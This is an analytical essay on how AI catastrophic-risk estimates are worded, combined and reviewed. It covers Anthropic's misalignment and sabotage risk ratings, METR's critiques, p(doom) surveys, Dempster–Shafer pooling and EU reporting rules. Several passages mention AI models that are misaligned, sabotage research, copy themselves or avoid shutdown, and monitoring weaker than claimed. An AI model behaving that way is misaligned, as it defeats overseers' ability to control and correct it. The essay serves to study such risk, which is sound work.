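Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient to account for pathways nobody listed. Thezvi objects that Anthropic drew up the list and then worked out a defence for each item, so its success on the eight listed pathways is weak evidence that it would succeed on a ninth. The eight would be better evidence if they had been chosen after the defences were in place, as a held-out test. This objection seems right, and it is also why Kaplan and Garrick wanted a separate "other" category with its own estimate.

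### Why "very low" became "low"

According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, Anthropic held that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution because its uncertainty had increased. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It is unclear whether the new rating means that Anthropic thinks catastrophe is more likely or that it is less confident in its estimate.

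The change from "very low" to "low" could legitimately reflect both the risk and the uncertainty about it. The formula defines risk as an expected value, and, as with the reactor estimates, wider error bounds can raise the mean even when the median stays the same. If Anthropic's median estimate for the probability of some catastrophic outcome stayed at 0.1% while its 95th percentile rose from 0.5% to 3%, the mean of a log-normal distribution would rise from about 0.16% to 0.85%. If "very low" meant a mean below 0.5%, the wider error bounds would be enough to change the label to "low", without any added caution.

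Anthropic's explanation reads more like an allowance for uncertainty than a recalculated mean, though, and the public label does not distinguish the two. The company needs stronger safeguards if the central estimate has risen, but better tests might bring the rating back down if only the uncertainty has grown.

The wording is also inconsistent. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Total risk can't be lower than any of its parts, so, as thezvi points out, the total had to be at least "low" regardless of general uncertainty. Anthropic could reply that its rating covers only accidental misalignment, since it left engineered misalignment out of the main analysis on the grounds that the risk was low. But then the risk it left out has a higher rating than the arguments supported for the risk it analysed.

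In the chemical and biological weapons section of its August document, Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". This correction shows that the earlier rating was too favourable, whereas the new misalignment rating does not show whether the risk grew after February or had been higher all along. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August document also disclosed eleven months of contractor exchanges without bioweapon filters.

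Separate scales for probability and confidence, like the IPCC's, would have distinguished these possibilities. With invented figures, a two-part statement might have read: "We judge the probability to be below 1 in 1,000, as in February. Our confidence has fallen from high to medium because we saw unexpected behaviour in recent incidents." The IPCC's likelihood terms would be too imprecise, since the lowest covers 0 to 1%. But Anthropic had already used the two-part form in February, when it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

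### How readers interpret the words

Psychologists have tested what people understand by such words, mostly with sentences about climate change. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities the authors intended. Some participants saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range inside each sentence. Interpretations varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when people had the table. Including ranges in the sentences brought interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions.

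In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,792 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. As before, people's interpretations were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numerical ranges helped.

The result also holds outside climate science. In *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested how 924 people online interpreted the probability terms that US intelligence agencies use. When a numerical range followed the term in brackets, 66% of interpretations on average matched the official definition, compared with 32% when readers had no definitions. Letting people see the definitions by opening a table or hovering over the term did not help substantially. A developer that defined "low" only in an appendix should expect many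 readers to misunderstand it.

In experiments by Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011), people also took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a severe outcome than when it described a neutral one. Readers might therefore take "a very low risk of catastrophe" to mean a higher probability than its author intended. But none of these experiments used AI risk reports, and few of their participants had a professional reason to read such a document closely.

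A company might still prefer words because it fears that admitting to a wide range will make people trust it less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They presented figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. One experiment was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another ran on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

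This is encouraging for numerical ranges, but the experiments used measured statistics. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200 for a catastrophe might worry readers more than a range around an immigration figure. Readers would also ask who chose the endpoints. Anthropic has a more basic reason for leaving a number out of its section on automated research. It says its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. It could publish their separate estimates to show readers how much they differ.

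### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their conclusions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly reported whether an AI model reaches a level of dangerous capability, instead of rating the overall risk. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has levels called "High" and "Critical". In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", with alert thresholds below them. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cyber capability but not the critical level.

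Outsiders can check a capability finding more easily than a risk rating, but capability is only one input to that rating. OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "low" are both partly precautions, but only OpenAI stated next to the label what evidence was missing, so readers could tell why it had chosen the higher level.

### What METR endorsed

METR's first review, in October 2025, supported the pilot report's rating, as did a review by an internal Anthropic team. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that both teams saw evidence the public did not and doubted some of the arguments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clearly represented but wanted more analysis in places.

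METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report did not adequately support this rating, and raises significant issues with its analytical rigour. This does not mean the risk is high, since a rating can be correct even if the argument for it is poor. Readers need to know both whether the rating is correct and whether the argument supports it. METR published its original review and the updated one, which took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, so readers could see how the assessment developed.

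The October 2026 review most clearly separates a rating from its justification. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the AI models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

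Two assessors who agree on today's risk for different reasons may disagree sharply about next year's. In a hypothetical example, each assessor multiplies the probabilities that an AI model is misaligned, that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards fail.

| Assessor | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once the AI model is certainly capable enough |
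| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts the alignment training | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Relies on limited capability | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

Their estimates are identical now but later differ by a factor of 20. Anthropic and METR differ less sharply than this, because Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is also about what its AI models can't do. Still, if METR is right about the main reason for the "low" rating, the rating should expire as capabilities grow, and a report should state the condition under which it does.

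Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The more often the methods miss a high risk, the weaker the evidence a "low" rating provides. Suppose that, before reading a risk report, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods produce a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low. If the methods also produce "low" 5% of the time when the risk is high, the rating reduces the 20% to about 1%. If they do so 60% of the time, it reduces the 20% only to 14%. The published rating would be the same in both cases, and adding a confidence level would help only if it reflected how often the methods miss a high risk.

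A third reader, thezvi, was inclined to call the risk "medium" instead, and became slightly less reassured after reading the arguments, having expected better ones. Nobody has defined "low" or "medium", so it is unclear how much thezvi and METR disagree about the risk and how much only about the words.

### A disagreement about a threshold

In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where automation has doubled the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the AI models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

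These two conclusions are compatible, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. The disagreement is also easier to examine than one over "low", since both sides are estimating the same ratio. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR used scores on well-specified tests to estimate that progress at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to AI models. An estimate that close to the threshold should come with a range, because a small error either way would change the answer about whether it had been crossed. Choosing the tests and deciding how much of the speed-up automation caused also require judgement. Anthropic had updated the threshold's definition in the same report, so readers have to check which version a statement refers to.

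### How independent the second opinion is

A reviewer who relies on a company's evidence can more easily find errors in the company's reasoning than in the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October 2026 review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR changed only minor wording and some details of method, and its conclusions stayed the same. Disclosing this was useful because it lets readers see that the agreement between METR and Anthropic comes from two analyses of the same evidence.

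The internal version included examples, withheld from the public, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers could not have known this from the public rating. METR had much better access for the November assessment, when four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, which one of its founders said could have helped competitors. METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

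Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should first produce new evidence rather than try to verify these claims, and should publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the quality of the investigators' work. Commercial secrets limit what investigators can publish. For example, when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI models and the company Hugging Face, it published a description of its methods but not the prompts or code. Even that description is more useful to an outside scientist than a second organisation's unsupported statement about the risk.

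## Extinction probabilities and the belief-and-plausibility proposal

Unlike Anthropic's risk reports, which cover existing AI models, estimates of the chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity mostly concern systems nobody has built. They are often given as a bare percentage, known as p(doom). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

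### The event behind each number

Several of the most quoted figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute published the full results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise them. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. People often shorten this to "extinction", as Lohn does.

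The institute also regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026, it added the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the first results, which are the medians of the four models' answers.

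| Source | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within a decade |
| Collaboration, sceptical group | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | 0.10% by 2100 |
| Collaboration, concerned group | The same | 25% by 2100 |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
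| AIRO, September 2026 | AI is the immediate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 |

The estimated probability can vary a good deal with the choice of event. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites an earlier study that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.38%, and the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%. The University of Queensland (2026) reports a survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody acts, though $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe.

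Deadlines also change as people repeat a figure. The Irish Times article changed Hubinger's "next decade" to 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance for the decade would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

But differences in definition do not explain the whole spread. AIRO's event is the killing of at least a tenth of humanity, which includes extinction, so Hubinger's estimate implies a chance of more than 10% by 2036, whereas AIRO gives 6% by 2050.

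AIRO's 6% summarizes forecasts that range from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but a good score on questions that resolve soon is weak evidence of skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2050. The dashboard also changes over time. In October, Harford gave its 2050 figure as under 5%, so anyone who quotes it should include the date.

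The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the expert panel's forecasts for different rates of AI progress. The median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. These numbers are more useful than the overall 2% to a reader who has a view on how fast AI will improve.

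### Why the two groups disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. They chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the 250-fold gap does not measure how much experts in general disagree. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The sceptics' median ended at 0.12% and the concerned experts' at 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

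Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of them only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

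Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much a good crux can change a risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it does, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. Either way, their estimate would still be far above the median sceptic's.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought that AI would very probably surpass humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, such as extinction or a halving of the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. A question that ends at 2100 makes this disagreement about timing look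 like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. These assumptions are informal versions of incompatible risk models, and little that happens before 2030 would show which is right.

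Field (2025) found a similar division among 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from safety research, so Field recommends explaining those ideas better. That might help some people, but only about a tenth of the experts Field contacted responded, and in the collaboration, sceptics who understood the arguments still rejected them.

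### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these probabilities. In a new preface to their 2026 reissue of the essay, they write that recent estimates are no more rigorous than earlier ones.

They argue that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom without giving them a reason, so a forecaster whose estimate supports a restriction must be able to justify that estimate. Car insurers can justify theirs with records of similar drivers, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. There is also no theory of how technology and governments will develop comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, which they can defend only by pointing to their success on other questions.

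Narayanan and Kapoor think such a record doesn't help with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that you would need about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher.

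Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A habit of overestimating rare events is therefore detectable in principle, but finding 1,000 rare events similar enough to extinction by AI for the results to be relevant is much harder.

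They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. They also argue that an unsure forecaster will report the top of their range, because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they explain that the score rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be correct should report about 0.5%, which is also the right probability to use for a bet, so the scoring rule has not inflated the estimate.

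Readers can misunderstand the numbers too. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as optimistic. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) points out that most probabilities the public sees, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. When an AI researcher says "20%", people assume that the number came from a similar one. If a financial adviser told a client that the chance of ruin was 0.05%, the client would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed.

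Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general. Both think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can inform policy, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

### Replies from forecasters

Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vague words such as "negligible". Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, also argues that numbers show how people would respond to new evidence.

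In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second sees an 80% chance. If the attack happens, the first might raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand, and the second only to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack times a one in a thousand risk of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. To be consistent, their estimate after the attack could be no higher than one in 10,000. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" after it.

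Hickman also cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. These rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while some news outlets still argued that it would not happen. Forecasters can evidently do well on an event with few close precedents. But these forecasters got new evidence every day and learned the outcome within weeks, and people forecasting extinction have neither advantage.

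Smaller harms could provide a partial check on extinction forecasts. The expert panel's median forecast was a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by that date. Harford thinks AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses are useful for the same reason. Very inaccurate forecasts of such events would at least be a reason to trust the forecasters less.

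In a comment on the essay on the AI Snake Oil blog, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but that is also a forecast with no track record. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asks whether those policies should also help if it is high.

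Another reader pointed out that a p(doom) combines the danger with a guess about how people will respond to it. If astronomers were certain to deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance that it would kill anyone would be close to zero, but only because they would act. Forecasters should therefore state what response they assume.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an unexplained percentage is a poor basis for restricting anyone, so it makes sense to publish the reasoning and the range along with the number. Replacing the number with a word would only make the estimate harder to check.

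### Belief and plausibility

Lohn recommends changing what experts are asked. In addition to a probability, Lohn would ask them how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers give a triplet:

[*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* + *N* + *I* = 1

*C* is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it will not, and *I* is ignorance. Two measures follow:

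Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

The player who has seen one star and two blanks on a six-sided die has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a star is 1/6, and Plausibility is 4/6.

The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a 2002 survey by Sentz and Ferson at Sandia National Laboratories, explains that an analyst can give weight to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. Shafer (1992) treats a partly reliable witness as a standard case. In Lohn's version, Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, which gives [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The 0.8 supports his guilt, and the 0.2 is assigned to neither guilt nor innocence because an unreliable accusation isn't evidence for either.

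In *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim. This fits the witness example well, but for AI it means that a Belief of 0.001 is a 0.1% chance that the available evidence proves a catastrophe is coming. A regulator needs to know how likely the catastrophe is, and waiting for a high Belief would mean delaying until there is something close to proof. Plausibility has the opposite weakness, because it is close to 1 for any event that nobody has evidence against, however far-fetched.

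The triplet is more useful for finding out what an expert means by a number. Lohn shows that a probability of 25% could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0] or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant except how chance will turn out. An expert who gives the second admits to knowing almost nothing, so further research might change their estimate a great deal.

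### Turning a triplet into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this gives 0.001/0.004, or 25%. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. The choice of method matters a lot when ignorance is high.

| Triplet | Lohn's formula | Ignorance split equally |
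| --- | --- | --- |
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] (the die) | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 50% |
| [0.001, 0, 0.999] | 100% | 50% |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% |

Lohn's formula assumes that the missing evidence would point each way in the same proportion as the available evidence. That is reasonable for the die, where the player has seen half the faces, but it gives absurd results when there is almost no evidence. In the fourth row, an expert has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, yet the formula treats catastrophe as certain. Lohn describes ignorance as equivalent to starting from a probability of 50%, but evidence as weak as that in the third row should barely change that probability.

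The last row is the sceptics' triplet in one of Lohn's main examples, which shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. Half of the sceptics' triplet is ignorance. If they split that ignorance equally, their probability is 25% instead of 0.1%. To reach 0.1% by equal splitting with the same Belief, they would need [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001], which leaves almost no ignorance. An analyst therefore cannot work out from a probability alone how ignorant an expert feels. Lohn acknowledges that this takes another question and an assumption.

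### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both begin by multiplying each part of A's triplet by each part of B's. If both experts are certain about everything else, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]:

- They agree on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- They agree on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
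- They conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

If the experts instead leave everything else to ignorance, their judgments don't conflict, and the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32%. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats each expert as only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% of each triplet to ignorance. The table includes a third method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who have judged the same evidence.

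| How the analyst treats the experts' 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
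| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. They also make a combined Belief hard to interpret unless the report names the rule and explains how the analyst treated each expert's remainder.

The 4.2% looks strange because it is lower than either expert's figure. Dempster's rule gives the same answer here as Bayes' theorem would if the experts had independent evidence and both started from even odds. From a starting point of 50%, both experts' evidence pointed away from catastrophe, and putting it together lowers the estimate further. If they had started from 1%, the same two figures would be evidence *for* catastrophe, and the combined odds would be

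(0.15/0.85) × (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.4

This corresponds to a probability of 81%. Whoever combines extinction forecasts in this way therefore has to ask the experts where they started.

The assumption of independence matters even more with larger groups. Suppose 11 experts each give 20%, which was the final median in the concerned group of 11. If each expert assigns the other 80% to the event not happening, Dempster's rule combines their estimates into a probability of about 1 in 4 million. If the 80% instead represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 91%. Neither figure would be defensible for people who had read much of the same material and debated it together.

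### Experts who share their evidence

Logarithmic pooling avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly. With equal weights, it takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results so they add up to one. For ordinary probabilities, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, combined estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for one possible precursor of existential risk into 2.6%, which is what this method gives. A simple average would give 4.3%.

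Lohn favours logarithmic pooling partly because of its external Bayesianity, which means that a group gets the same answer whether it pools its members' probabilities and then updates on new evidence, or updates each member's probability and then pools. Lohn wrongly defines this property as getting the same answer whatever order the experts are combined in.

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned expert puts it at 25%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their estimates rise to about 1% and 77%.

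| Method | Before the evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple average | 12.6% | 59% | 39% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 1.8% | 15% | 15% |

This consistency is useful for a panel that revises its forecasts often, but it does not make 1.8% a good summary of the dispute. For small probabilities, logarithmic pooling is almost the same as the geometric averaging that Rasmussen's team used for the control rods. Lewis and colleagues' objection applies here too, since neither side believes 1.8%. A bystander who thought each side equally likely to be right should bet at 12.6%, seven times as high.

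In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe due to out-of-control AI, but similarly warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates preferred to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

### Objections from Zadeh and Pearl

Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can assign certainty to an explanation that two experts both consider very unlikely. Suppose one investigator of a blackout is 99% sure that a software fault caused it and gives sabotage 1%, while another is 99% sure that a storm caused it and also gives sabotage 1%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between them and gives sabotage 100%, because it is the only explanation that neither has ruled out. Yager's rule gives sabotage a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance.

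The problem arises because each investigator gave the other's explanation no chance. If each had assigned 98% to their own explanation, 1% to sabotage and 1% to ignorance, Dempster's rule would give 49% to each of the main explanations and 1.5% to sabotage. Analysts can therefore avoid the worst results by not accepting claims of complete certainty. Zadeh also conjectured that some evidence cannot be combined. In response, Yen's *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* presents a version of the theory that the conjecture does not affect.

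Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, found problems with how the theory represents incomplete knowledge, updates beliefs and pools evidence. In particular, it can fail at reasoning by cases. Suppose one person writes "heads" or "tails" on a hidden note and another then tosses a fair coin. The chance that the note matches the coin is 1/2 whichever word is on it. But an analyst who knows nothing about the note will get a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1 for a match, since neither result of the toss proves it or rules it out. Reading the note changes both figures to 1/2, whichever word is on it. The analyst knew beforehand that this would happen but could not use that knowledge within the theory.

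In *A new approach to updating beliefs*, Fagin and Halpern proposed a different updating rule that avoids many of the known problems. In the coin example, their rule gives a consistent result, but the range stays at 0 to 1 after the analyst reads the note, so the analyst learns nothing from it.

*The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* replies that Pearl's argument is correct under its assumptions but questions whether those assumptions are always needed. Pearl also saw some merit in the approach because, as Lohn notes, he thought its language matched the way people summarise what they have observed. Lohn's two extra questions have this advantage even if nobody combines the answers with a formula.

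### Interval probabilities

An analyst can also express ignorance with an interval between the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows. For the die, this interval is 1/6 to 4/6, the same as the range from Belief to Plausibility. The two approaches can differ when analysts combine experts' estimates. An interval that covers experts A and B runs from 15% to 20%, but Dempster's rule gave 4.2%, which is outside that range. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may no longer be bounds on a probability after analysts combine conflicting evidence.

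Intervals are also easier to update, because an analyst can apply Bayes' theorem to each end. Updating on the evidence in the example above changes the interval from 0.1%–25% to roughly 1%–77%. Readers can see that the risk has risen and that the disagreement is still large.

One extreme expert can set either end of an interval, and an interval from 0 to 100% stays the same whatever evidence arrives. An interval also doesn't show whether most experts' estimates are near the bottom or the top, so a report should list the individual estimates as well.

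People who disagree about the probability can still agree on a decision, as with the desalination plant on the Colorado River. Both groups in the collaboration should support a safety measure that is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.05%. Many of the sceptics thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of most people dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance.

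## Reporting standards and legal requirements

Companies that build frontier AI models now have legal duties to report on catastrophic risk. The main rules are the European Union's code of practice and state laws in California and New York. None of them requires a developer to publish a numerical probability. Researchers have proposed two voluntary ways to disclose more, a reporting standard called STREAM and a method for stating how confident a developer is in a safety argument.

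### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others wrote its Safety and Security chapter.

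Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Providers that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

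The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Later that month, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release.

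Signatories to the code must write scenarios for each systemic risk, model how their AI could lead to the harm, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. They can express the estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats", with or without numbers. The code's examples include the single word "moderate", "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

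AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance on current practice and describes it as quantifying probability and severity, although a signatory who writes "moderate" has not quantified either.

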